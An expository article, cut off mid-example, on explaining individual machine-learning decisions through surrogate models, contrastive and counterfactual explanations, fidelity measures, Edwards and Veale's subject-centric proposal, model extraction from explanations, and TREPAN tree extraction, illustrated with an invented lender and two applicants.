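# Explaining individual model decisions: surrogate, contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and what they lose in faithfulness

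## What explaining one decision means, and how its faithfulness is measured

An explanation of an individual model decision tells a person why a trained model gave a particular output, such as why this applicant was refused a loan or why this patient got a high risk score. The need for such explanations is older than modern machine learning. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. Nobody could have guessed from a rejection letter that the program marked down women and ethnic minorities. It made no reference to ethnicity, but it could still do this because surnames and places of birth indicated applicants' sex and ethnicity.

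Many of the models now in use are black boxes. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give two reasons: the owner may keep the model secret, or the model may be too complicated for any human to follow. Either way, an outsider can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. The usual response is to leave the model as it is and explain it with something simpler. This may be a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the black box, either everywhere or near one input; a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this outcome and not that one?"; or a counterfactual explanation, a changed input for which the model would have decided otherwise.

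All of these leave things out, and the omissions can make an explanation wrong about the person who asked for it. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model behaves. Faithfulness has no single measure, and the existing measures do not all apply to the same kinds of explanation.

### A lender and two applicants

A classifier is a function that assigns each input record to one of a fixed set of classes. A learning procedure builds it from past records whose correct classes are given. The classifier accepts any record in the right format, including one that describes no real person. The query is the record whose classification someone wants explained, and it can be real or invented.

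Take an imaginary lender that looks at two figures, income and savings, both in thousands of euros. It approves an application if

income + 2 × savings ≥ 50

with one exception: it refuses anyone with savings above 15 and income under 30. Suppose that a learning procedure found this rule in old loan files, exception included, and that applicants never get to see it.

Ana has an income of 38 and savings of 4. Her total is 46, so the lender refuses her. Ben has an income of 28 and savings of 16. His total of 60 would otherwise be more than enough, but he falls under the exception, so the lender refuses him too. The lender refuses 400 of every 1,000 applicants, and for 30 of those 400 the exception is the only reason, as it is for Ben.

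On a graph with income along the bottom and savings up the side, every possible applicant is a point. The decision boundary is the line where the lender's decision changes. Up to savings of 15, the boundary is a straight slope, along which more savings make up for less income. Above 15, it is a vertical line at an income of 30. Real credit models have far more than two inputs, so nobody can draw their boundaries, which is a large part of why their decisions are hard to explain.

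### Scope and method

Explanations differ in how much of the model they cover. Legal scholars call an explanation model-centric if it describes the whole model, and subject-centric if it starts from one query and covers only the part of the model around it. Ana and Ben would get the same model-centric explanation but different subject-centric ones. Computer scientists use "global" and "local" for roughly the same distinction. Guidotti and colleagues treat the two as separate problems. They define explaining the model as finding a comprehensible predictor that mimics the black box as a whole, and explaining an outcome as accounting for the result on one record, which doesn't require explaining the rest of the black box's logic.

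Explainers also differ in where they get their information. A decompositional explainer uses the model's internal structure, such as the weights of a neural network or the branches of a decision tree, so it needs access to that structure. A pedagogical explainer submits records to the model and learns from its outputs, without looking inside it.

Either scope can be combined with either method. Someone could run ten thousand made-up applicants through the lender's model and fit one simple tree to the outputs, which would be pedagogical and cover the whole model. Slightly changing only Ana's figures and observing the outputs is also pedagogical, but it covers a single query. With access to the lender's code, a person could print out the entire rule or trace only Ana's record through it. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, also keep the two distinctions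 separate, but they call the methods "black-box" and "white-box".

To explain a model by questioning it from outside, the explainer must be able to query it at will, rather than rely on a fixed set of past decisions, and must know which features it uses. Guidotti and colleagues list both requirements as open issues and set them aside because they found too little written about them. An applicant to a real bank can rarely count on either.

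The word "pedagogical" has a technical sense and an ordinary one, and only the technical sense concerns how an explanation is made. In the technical sense, the black box is the teacher and the explainer is the pupil, whether or not any human learns anything. In the ordinary sense, the word describes teaching people. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) calls simplified models "a useful pedagogical device" for teaching trained professionals to predict what a complex system will do, and *The Relations Between Pedagogical and Scientific Explanations of Algorithms* (Pégny, 2020) uses the term for explanation to a lay audience. The two senses are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same surrogates, but an explanation can fit one without the other. For example, a tree with a thousand leaves, learned entirely from a model's answers, is technically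 pedagogical but would teach an applicant nothing. A bank clerk who reads a short scorecard aloud is giving a decompositional explanation, not a technically pedagogical one, but it probably teaches the applicant well.

### Fact and foil

People want to hear only some of an event's causes. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but people normally name only the spark. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton defended the view that to explain something is to give its causes, but that view doesn't specify which ones. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses the comparison in the question to select them. The drought answers "Why is there a famine in India this year rather than in other years?", while the government's failure to build up food reserves may answer "Why in India rather than in other countries?" The field took from Lipton the terms "fact" for the outcome that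 occurred and "foil" for the outcome it is compared with.

On this account, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of the disease, but only if Jones did not have syphilis. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a more permissive test, which requires only a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lipton objects using Lewis's own example of a visit to Monash University rather than Oxford. If both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass his test, since it could never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain the choice. A lender would make the same mistake by citing low savings to explain why Ana was refused a loan and her neighbour got one, if the neighbour's savings are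 just as low.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought these ideas into computer science. The review, published in print in 2019, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences. Its first major finding is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers only the first question, since being hot is also a reason to turn on the air conditioning. Contrast also makes explaining easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs and leave out the eyes and wings.

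Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every why-question has an implied foil. They hold that some questions concern a plain fact, usually out of curiosity, and call for the whole chain of causes. Gijsbers has since argued for reconciling the two positions. The dispute hardly matters for people who have received a refusal letter, because they expected one outcome and got another. Van Bouwel and Weber's list of the forms a contrast can take is more useful to them. Ana may want to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it refuses her now when it approved her last year. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others, and if she asks a system only "why?", it has no way to determine which contrast she means.

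A foil is a different outcome, whereas a counterfactual, in the sense that matters here, is a different cause. Miller separates the two, and Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, note that people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. Ana's foil is approval, while a counterfactual would be a version of her record with different figures. Her contrastive question could also be answered without a counterfactual, for example with a list of the features whose presence or absence led to the refusal. The distinction is clearest when a model has many classes. If someone asks why a record was classified as a beetle rather than a spider, a counterfactual may change the record into one the model classifies as a fly, which doesn't answer the question. A yes-or-no decision has only one other outcome, so the distinction blurs there, as *Contrastive Explanations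 That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) acknowledges.

Lipton writes that the experiment we would really like to run compares Smith with himself in a world where he never fell ill, rather than with Jones. Nobody can observe that world, but we can more or less run the equivalent experiment on a classifier by altering the record and submitting it again. Lipton also points out that it is awkward to ask what would have been different earlier if the result had been different, because so many things might have been. If the lender had approved Ana, she might have had more income, more savings or a bit of both, and we need an added rule to choose among these possibilities.

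### Fidelity, and the two meanings of accuracy

For surrogates the standard measure is fidelity. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define it as an average over N inputs:

fidelity = (1/N) × [L(B(x₁), E(x₁)) + … + L(B(x_N), E(x_N))]

B is the black box, E is the surrogate (the "explanation model"), and L is a score that compares their outputs on the same input. In the simplest version, L is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they do not, and fidelity is the share of inputs on which they agree. Balagopalan and colleagues also use an error for L, so that a good surrogate scores near zero. It is therefore worth checking which version a paper reports.

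The formula needs a specified set of inputs to give a number. A surrogate fitted around Ana may agree with the lender on nearly every record close to hers and on far fewer across all 1,000 applicants, and both figures are its fidelity. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between how simple the surrogate is, how large a domain it covers and how accurately it describes the model there. They warn that most current methods will at best be "locally reliable but globally misleading". They compare such surrogates to Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where Newtonian physics fails, but someone given a local surrogate usually hasn't been told where the surrogate fails. Average fidelity can also be high while all the disagreements fall on the same few people.

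Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, partly because both are calculated the same way. Guidotti and colleagues compute accuracy by comparing a model's predictions with the actual outcomes, and fidelity by comparing them with the black box's predictions instead. Suppose a black box correctly predicts whether 90 of 100 borrowers will repay, and a surrogate agrees with it on 90 of the 100, giving a fidelity of 0.9. The surrogate's accuracy could be as high as 1.0, if the ten disagreements are the black box's ten mistakes, or as low as 0.8, if the black box was correct in all ten.

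So "simpler models are less accurate" can refer to two different losses. A lender that replaces its model with a simpler one may predict repayment worse and lose money on bad loans. If it instead keeps its model and uses a simpler one only to explain decisions, its lending is unaffected, but applicants get a wrong account of the decision wherever the two models disagree. A surrogate could even predict repayment better than the lender's model and still give a false description of why the lender refused Ben.

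High fidelity in matching outputs does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses "fidelity" more strictly, for agreement with the mechanisms behind a prediction. If postcode tracks income in the test data, a surrogate based on postcode can match an income-based model on every record and still give every applicant the wrong reason. Researchers therefore use other tests too. One, in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), removes the features that an explanation ranks as important, one after another, and checks how the black box responds. Another, which *Evaluating Explainability* calls a white box check, applies the explanation method to a transparent model whose reasons are already known. The lender can serve as that model, because anyone can compare an explanation of Ana's or Ben's refusal with the actual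 rule.

### Validity and minimality

The fidelity formula doesn't apply to a counterfactual explanation, which contains no imitation of the model to compare with the original. Counterfactuals are judged instead on validity and minimality. Validity means that the changed input changes the model's decision. Minimality means that the change is no larger than needed to do so, under a stated measure of distance, and it provides the rule for choosing that Lipton's backward-looking question lacked. Poché and colleagues combine both properties in one definition: a counterfactual is the input closest to the query among all those the model classifies differently.

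Mertes and colleagues invented a small classifier for an experiment, and it illustrates both properties. It sorts historical documents into forged and authentic. A document counts as forged if it has 50 words or fewer, or if it has 51 to 150 words and its parchment is light or medium in colour. Every other document counts as authentic, and the year of creation has no effect. A document of 120 words on light parchment therefore counts as forged. "It would have counted as authentic with 140 words" is invalid, because it would still have counted as forged. "It would have counted as authentic with 200 words" is valid but not minimal, because 151 words would have been enough. "It would have counted as authentic on dark parchment" is also valid.

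Whether the dark parchment is a smaller change than 31 extra words depends on how one weighs colour against length. The person who builds the explanation sets that weighting by choosing a distance measure, since nothing in the classifier determines it. The best-known choice scales each feature by how much it typically varies in the data. Poché and colleagues list closeness to the query and a small number of changed features as separate aims. The two can conflict, because a slight shift in five features may be nearer to the query than a big shift in one, but much harder to act on.

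Checking validity takes only one more query to the model. But a counterfactual that passes both tests still describes the model's behaviour at only two points, the original input and its altered copy. Mertes and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is told that a higher income would have made them creditworthy. Even if this is true, the applicant cannot tell whether skin colour also affected the decision.

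## Edwards and Veale's 2017 proposal for explanations centred on the person

The terms "model-centric" and "subject-centric" come from *Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017), an article on European data protection law. Lilian Edwards is a professor of internet law, and Michael Veale was then a doctoral researcher specialising in machine learning in the public sector. They ask whether a legal right to an explanation would help people harmed by automated decisions, and mostly doubt that it would. In the third part of the article, they set the legal question aside and consider which explanations engineers can build and for whom those explanations are likely to fail.

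### One explanation for everyone

Edwards and Veale avoid the computer scientists' word "global" because they expect it to confuse readers from other disciplines. Their "model-centric" also covers more. Besides the way a model turns inputs into outputs, it takes in the purpose and history of the model. They list five sorts of information:

- setup information: what the builders wanted the model to do, which family of model they chose (a neural network, say) and how they configured it before training
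- training metadata: what the training data contained, where it came from, and what the model predicts
- performance metrics: how well the model predicts on new data, including for particular subgroups
- estimated global logics: simplified accounts of how the whole model works, such as an importance score for each variable or a set of extracted rules
- process information: how the builders trained and tested the model, and how they screened it for undesirable properties

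The imaginary lender could fit all this on a few pages and send them to every applicant. A regulator would find much of it useful. Edwards and Veale think this sort of information is suited to checking procedural regularity, which means that a company applies the same system to everyone and does not quietly swap it for another.

Ana would get less out of it, because she would learn that the lender tested its model properly but not what kept her from getting a loan. Ben could be worse informed than before. A fair summary of the lender's global logic is that income and savings both help, and that savings count twice as much as income. Yet the lender refused Ben because his savings were high and his income was not.

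Models with many variables are hard to explain as a whole because each added variable multiplies the number of possible records. If every variable can take ten values, two variables allow 100 combinations and twenty allow 100 billion billion. Computer scientists call this the curse of dimensionality. Complex models also combine the variables in many ways at once, so a full explanation soon becomes unwieldy. Edwards and Veale propose explaining the model only in the region around one record, where it may behave much more simply.

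Edwards and Veale illustrate this with a drawing of a winding decision boundary and two refused applicants. One only has to increase a single variable. The other is in a pocket of refusals and could get out by raising or lowering either variable. Ana and Ben are in roughly these positions. Ana needs 4 more in income or 2 more in savings. Ben needs 2 more in income or 1 *less* in savings, because at savings of exactly 15 the exception no longer applies and his total of 58 is more than enough.

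Edwards and Veale admit that the explanation for the person in the pocket is unsatisfactory. That person will probably want to know why the model has such odd pockets, which is a question about the whole model. Even a perfectly accurate subject-centric explanation may therefore leave them asking for a model-centric one.

### Four kinds of explanation for Ana

Edwards and Veale divide subject-centric explanations into four kinds, by the question each one answers. Researchers have since run experiments comparing how people react to these kinds.

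A sensitivity-based explanation tells Ana which changes to her record would have changed the decision, here 4 more in income or 2 more in savings. The field now calls this a counterfactual explanation. Edwards and Veale also class LIME as sensitivity-based, but LIME scores how much each feature mattered near the query. These scores are not interchangeable with a counterfactual, because Ana could learn from them that savings matter twice as much as income without learning how much more of either she needs.

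A case-based explanation shows her the training records most similar to her own. She might see that a past borrower with an income of 37 and savings of 5 failed to repay. This gives her a precedent to argue with but no rule, and it reveals another person's finances. A case-based explanation might serve Ben rather well. The learning procedure found the exception in old loan files, so the files closest to his presumably include people with high savings and low incomes who defaulted.

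With a demographic-based explanation, Ana would learn about the other applicants the lender refused. Of the 400 refused applicants, 370 had totals below 50, as she did. If the lender also recorded sex, she might discover that it refuses women more often than men, which she could not find out by changing her own two figures. Ben would learn that he differs from most people in his group, but not why he is in it.

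A performance-based explanation describes how reliable the model is for people like Ana. Edwards and Veale phrase the question as "Am I a difficult case?" The lender might reply that its model is wrong about 10% of borrowers overall but about 25% of those with totals near 50, which would give Ana grounds to ask for a second look. However, a lender can count mistakes only among people it lent money to, since it never finds out whether the others would have repaid. If it has refused everyone in Ben's position for years, it has no recent evidence that such people are bad risks and no error rate to give him.

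### Asking before the decision

Edwards and Veale point out that the query behind a subject-centric explanation can be real, fictitious or exploratory. If the lender lets Ana submit her figures before she applies, she can get reasons specific to her before any decision has been made. This counters a legal argument made at the time by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who held that people could receive only general information about a system before it processed their data, and specific reasons only afterwards.

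Edwards and Veale would go further and let people explore. Ana would change her figures, watch the result and gradually build a mental picture of the model. Websites where people could try out their likely credit score already existed in 2017. Edwards and Veale describe this kind of design using the idea of "seams", borrowed from research on human-computer interaction. Seams are places where people can question a system and get to know it, whereas a seamless system hides its workings, so people attend only to its inputs and outputs. In one study they cite, seams helped new users reach an understanding comparable to that of experienced ones.

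They have less evidence that subject-centric explanations work better than model-centric ones. They rely on an experiment that Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent published in 1987, in which people completed a computer-assisted search task more successfully when the explanations were tied to their own inputs, even though both versions contained the same amount of information. The result is encouraging, but those people were using a computer to complete a task, whereas Ana is trying to understand a decision that somebody else's computer made about her.

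Edwards and Veale also note that people can explore a model more easily around themselves than around others, because it is hard to imitate another person convincingly. This is a serious limit when a system draws on someone's location history, contacts and browsing, though it hardly matters when a record consists of two numbers. They mention that even intelligence services now struggle to give their officers plausible false identities.

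The lender example shows a second limit. If Ana kept her income at 38 and tried every possible level of savings, she would never find the exception, because it applies only to incomes under 30. Ben would find it within two or three tries.

Edwards and Veale think companies' common worry that people will game a model they understand is overstated, at least for important public decisions. The evidence that harsher sentences deter crime is patchy, so prisoners are unlikely to have planned their lives around an algorithm that assesses them only after arrest. Someone who takes a course to improve a parole score may well benefit from the course. And people with money have probably already worked out any system that works only while nobody understands it.

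These arguments are less convincing for the lender. Ben could move 1,000 euros out of his savings the day before he applies and get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it. Still, a rule this easy to get around is probably a bad one, and keeping it secret mainly prevents the lender from finding that out.

### Who pays for the simplification

Edwards and Veale see two main barriers to good explanations, one of which is the subject matter. Explanations work best when a model has few variables and combines them in simple ways. Images and text are partial exceptions, because people can take in thousands of pixels at a glance, and a job applicant could make sense of a cover letter with the decisive words highlighted. But LinkedIn claimed to hold more than 100,000 variables on every user. Such variables can include text that a person types and then deletes, or how long they take to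 click. These details may be predictive, but people may lack the concepts to understand an explanation based on them.

The other barrier concerns the people who seek explanations, who have usually received a decision that looks wrong to them. Edwards and Veale think it reasonable to assume that these people are more likely than average to have unusual records. A subject-centric explanation replaces a region of the model with something simpler, which discards the outliers, much as a line of best fit ignores the stray points on a scatterplot. The explanation may therefore fail the people who wanted it, whom Edwards and Veale call "rare birds".

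They also argue that a simpler model used to explain an opaque one must lose some fidelity, because if it predicted exactly as well, there would be no reason to use the opaque one. It is unclear whether the simpler model's errors are scattered at random or concentrated among the people most likely to ask for an explanation. Edwards and Veale wrote that there was no empirical research on this. Balagopalan and colleagues have since measured gaps in fidelity between demographic groups, but those gaps do not show who is most likely to ask.

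To put numbers on the argument, suppose an explainer gives every applicant to the imaginary lender the surrogate "income + 2 × savings at least 50", which is the lender's rule without the exception.

| Group | Applicants | Surrogate disagrees with the lender | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Approved | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Refused | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Refused only because of the exception | 30 | 30 | 100% |

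The surrogate agrees with the lender on 970 of 1,000 applicants, an overall fidelity of 97%. But all 30 errors are among the 400 refused applicants, so it is wrong about 7.5% of them, and approved applicants rarely demand an explanation. If the errors were spread at random across all 1,000 applicants, only about 12 would involve refused applicants, or 3% of them. The surrogate is wrong about everyone in Ben's position, and its rule would give Ben the loan he was refused.

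The share rises if people like Ben are more likely to ask. Suppose one in ten of the 370 other refused applicants asks for an explanation, along with half of the 30 whom only the exception excludes. That makes 37 and 15 people, so the surrogate is wrong about 15 of the 52 who ask, or 29%. These rates are invented, but they show how a surrogate with 97% fidelity could mislead more than a quarter of the people who ask for an explanation.

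Even the 7.5% leaves some people out. Consider an applicant with an income of 18 and savings of 14. Her total is 46, the same as Ana's, and both the surrogate and the lender refuse her, so the surrogate counts as correct in her case. According to the surrogate, 2 more in savings would get her accepted. But with savings of 16 and an income of 18, she would fall under the exception, and the lender would refuse her again.

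The worry is serious, but the argument for it has some gaps. The claim that a good enough simple model would already have replaced the complex one applies to models that are opaque because they are complicated. The lender's model is opaque only because it is secret, and it can be stated in full in one sentence. Ben gets a wrong explanation because the explainer chose a surrogate with a single straight boundary, even though a simple and accurate description exists. The claim also depends on equating predictive accuracy with fidelity, and the two can differ.

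The size of the region matters too. An explainer who looked only at records very close to Ben's would correctly find that slightly more income or slightly less in savings changes the decision. When Ben explores, the answers come from the lender's model itself, so no simplification can obscure his case. The outlier argument is therefore a strong objection to surrogates that cover a wide area, but a much weaker one to the exploration that Edwards and Veale recommend.

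The assumption about who asks for an explanation is the hardest part to judge. Ben has four times Ana's savings and may well be more surprised than she is. But Ana only narrowly missed and may be just as annoyed, and many people with unusual records don't know that their records are unusual.

### Trade secrets and copied models

European data protection law leaves companies some room to withhold information that would reveal a trade secret. Edwards and Veale saw pedagogical explanations as a way around this, because they can be built by querying a model without seeing inside it. If a company already sells access to its model's predictions, outsiders might even build explanations without its consent. Their follow-up article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), suggested that modelling slices of a proprietary system could be a useful compromise.

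Edwards and Veale also claimed that nobody could easily turn pedagogical explanations back into a model that performs as well as the original. They gave two reasons. Most such explanations concern one person, so a copy would work only for people similar to those whose cases the company had explained. Also, if a model that was easier to explain were just as accurate, the company would not need pedagogical explanations.

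Neither reason is convincing. The first depends on people asking only about themselves, but Edwards and Veale want them to be able to submit invented records, which would let them ask about every kind of applicant. The second doesn't account for rivals who would accept a copy of the lender's model that is also a black box. The article cites researchers who had reconstructed commercial models from their predictions alone, although it adds that this is expensive.

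Later experiments have mostly gone against the claim, though how strongly depends on the kind of explanation. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes as each input changes. Many explanations of image classifiers use them. If a model simply adds up weighted inputs, its gradient is the list of weights, so one complete explanation reveals the whole model except for a constant. For more complex networks, Milli and colleagues needed far fewer queries to build a copy from gradients than from predictions. However, explainers usually compute gradients from a model's internal structure, so these results don't directly test Edwards and Veale's claim about pedagogical explanations.

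Counterfactual explanations can make a model easier to copy. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained neural networks on three public datasets, covering incomes in the United States, reoffending in Florida and credit card defaults in Taiwan. They then trained copies on the networks' predictions and counterfactual explanations. After 1,000 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on roughly 93% to 98% of test records. On the income data, a copy trained on predictions alone reached only 81%, even after about 8,000 queries.

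Aïvodji and colleagues also tried random invented records, as a copier would have to without knowing what real applicants look like. Fidelity on the income data fell to about 85%, which was still better than the copy made from predictions. Copies also improved when each query returned several different counterfactuals, which is a problem because applicants would want a choice of routes to a loan.

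A bank might hope to limit the damage by giving counterfactuals only to the people it refuses. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, showed that copying still works under that restriction. They also derived how quickly a copy improves. For a model with *d* inputs whose approved region is convex (it has no dents) with a smooth boundary, and with *n* counterfactuals that each give the closest approved record, the expected share of disagreements shrinks in proportion to

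n^(−2/(d−1))

With two inputs, ten times as many explanations cut the error to a hundredth. With 23 inputs, as in the Taiwanese credit data, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many. The curse of dimensionality makes models hard to explain, and it would then make them hard to copy too.

That protection is weaker than it looks, because the formula counts errors over all possible records, whereas the copy of the Taiwanese model reached 98% on records of actual cardholders, which probably make up only a small part of them. Dissanayake and Dutta also mention a harmless use for copies. Applicants could pool the explanations they have received and estimate their chances before applying, which would give them something like the exploration Edwards and Veale had in mind, without the bank's help.

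*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes a way to copy decision trees, and models that combine many trees, so that the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. The method needs a particular kind of optimal counterfactual, which real explanation services rarely provide, according to Magara, Zhang and colleagues in *CUTPURSE* (2026). *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) reports that for many other kinds of model, nobody has yet worked out how many queries a complete copy would need.

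Magara and colleagues also provide the best evidence for Edwards and Veale's position. They tested LIME and SHAP, another popular method for scoring features, on models of tabular data such as loan records. Across six datasets and five types of model, knowing which features the explanation ranked highest gave someone copying the model no systematic advantage over picking features at random. One part of LIME's output did help, but the copier could work out an equivalent from their own data. So these explanations revealed little about the model that its predictions did not. This offers a lender little reassurance, because the predictions alone were enough to make a good copy.

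Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. They warn that many of the studies changed several things at once, so the explanations may not account for all of the attackers' success. They also report that attacks that use explanations to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data repeatedly work best on outliers. A past borrower with a record like Ben's could therefore be the easiest to expose, as well as the hardest to describe.

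On this evidence, whether a lender can keep its model secret depends more on how many queries it answers than on whether its explanations are pedagogical. Ana's one or two queries don't threaten that secrecy. But exploration takes many queries, so a lender that limits them to protect its model also takes away the kind of explanation that would serve Ben best.

### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale doubt that better explanations would solve the main problem. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation seems like a remedy but changes little. They compare this to online consent, which people give by ticking a box under terms they have not read. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to do much with an explanation, and some do not want one. When Mario Costeja González took Google to the EU's highest court over a link to an old debt, he wanted the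 link removed and showed no interest in why it ranked so high. In the 2018 article, Edwards and Veale add that explanations often come too late, and that one person's case may not reveal discrimination that is visible across all of a system's users.

Edwards and Veale would rather have companies assess the risks of a system before using it, and have independent bodies certify systems or the organisations that run them. They also want civil society groups to be able to bring complaints without waiting for an individual to come forward, and they suggest secure depositories where outsiders could inspect models and data. Someone might then discover the lender's exception even if Ben never asked about it. They acknowledge that privacy seals, a form of certification, have a poor record, partly because the certifiers depend on fees from the companies they are supposed to police.

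## Decision trees learned from a model's answers, from TREPAN to ReasonX

The technical sense of "pedagogical" dates from the 1990s, when engineers were trying to turn neural networks into readable rules. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units that each add up weighted signals and send on the result. A trained network can predict well, but its weights mean little to a reader. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) sorted the existing rule-extraction methods into categories that researchers still use.

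### Rules from inside and outside the network

Their best-known criterion is translucency, meaning how much of the network's interior a method uses. Decompositional methods, which here write rules for each unit and then combine them, are at one end, and pedagogical methods are at the other. Eclectic methods mix the two, for instance by using the network's weights to choose which inputs a pedagogical learner focuses on.

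Andrews and colleagues also compared methods by the form their rules can take, the computation required, whether the network needs special training, and the quality of the rules. They judged quality by accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Consistency means that networks trained separately on the same problem yield rules that classify new cases the same way. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, extended the scheme to more kinds of network and to explanations other than rules.

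The vocabulary in older papers had not yet settled. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) used "global" for roughly what Andrews and colleagues called "pedagogical", and "local" for "decompositional". Neither term referred to explaining one case.

Craven saw problems with both families. Decompositional methods usually assumed that each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) was either on or off, which is often untrue. Their rule sets also grew with the network, even when the larger network had learned nothing more complicated. Pedagogical methods of the time mostly tested candidate rules against the network one by one. A rule can require a yes-or-no feature to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so *n* such features allow 3ⁿ rules, or about 3.5 billion for twenty features.

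### How TREPAN grows a tree

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) stopped testing candidate rules and introduced TREPAN, a program that learns a decision tree from the network's outputs. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that leads each record to an endpoint, or leaf, which gives its class. Craven chose the name TREPAN for its association with drilling into skulls, but it also stands for "trees parroting networks".

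TREPAN begins by running the network on the network's training examples and recording the class it predicts for each. It ignores the true classes because the aim is to describe the network, including its mistakes. The network serves as an oracle, a source that will classify any record submitted to it. The method does not require the oracle to be a neural network.

An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree grows, because every question divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating extra records and using the network to classify them, so that it has at least 1,000 records for a branch before it chooses a question there. Each generated record must fit the answers that lead to the branch. Within those limits, TREPAN picks each value at random, according to how often it occurs in the training data. This can produce odd combinations,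 since it treats the features as unrelated. The version in Craven's thesis reduces the problem by re-estimating the frequencies in branches where they differ significantly from those higher up.

Craven considered spreading the queries evenly over all possible records, which would suit a tree meant to be equally faithful everywhere. He favoured common records instead, because he expected many networks to have no description that was both short and accurate everywhere. This is a sensible way to raise average fidelity, but it uses the fewest queries on unusual records such as Ben's.

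A TREPAN tree can combine several conditions into one "m-of-n" test, which a record passes if it meets at least *m* of the *n* conditions. A medical tree might test whether a patient has at least two of chest pain, high blood pressure and an age over 60. To build such a test, TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the classes. It then tries adding other conditions, with *m* either unchanged or raised by one, and keeps the additions that improve the separation.

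Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the leaf where it has the most fidelity to gain, which it finds with this formula:

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of all records that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity here covers only those records, so reach × (1 − fidelity) is the share of all records that the tree gets wrong at that leaf. Suppose that in a tree for the imaginary lender, 150 of 1,000 applicants arrive at a leaf that approves them all, including the 30 whom only the exception excludes. Its priority is 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03. A leaf with 500 applicants and 40 errors has a priority of 0.04, so TREPAN would work on that one first, although its error rate is only 8%, compared with 20% at the other leaf.

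TREPAN stops splitting a branch once it can estimate with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the records there belong to one class, so a finished leaf can still contain a small share of records from other classes. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the original experiments.

### TREPAN's results

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data.

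| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees predicted more accurately than C4.5's on all four problems, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Learning from the network therefore worked better than learning directly from the network's training data. The promoter tree was also right more often than it agreed with the network, so it must have been right in some cases where the network was wrong.

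TREPAN's trees had fewer but longer questions than C4.5's. On the promoters dataset, TREPAN's nine questions contained about 24 conditions, compared with 11 for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik used tree size as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not ask anyone to read the trees. Their networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 units, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Craven later applied TREPAN to a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with a single question agreed with the network on nearly 80% of days, and adding up to 30 more questions barely improved the agreement. Yet simulated trading on the tree's predictions earned almost the same profit as trading on the network's. Craven's explanation was that many of the network's predictions were close to zero and the tree mostly got the large movements right. A trader loses little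 by confusing a tiny rise with a tiny fall. But Ana's total is only 4 short, so she needs an explanation that is accurate close to the boundary.

### From a tree to an answer for Ana

A surrogate tree covers every possible applicant, but it also yields an explanation for each one. Suppose a program like TREPAN has learned this small tree from the lender's answers:

- income of at least 40: approve
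- income under 40 and savings of at least 10: approve
- income under 40 and savings under 10: refuse

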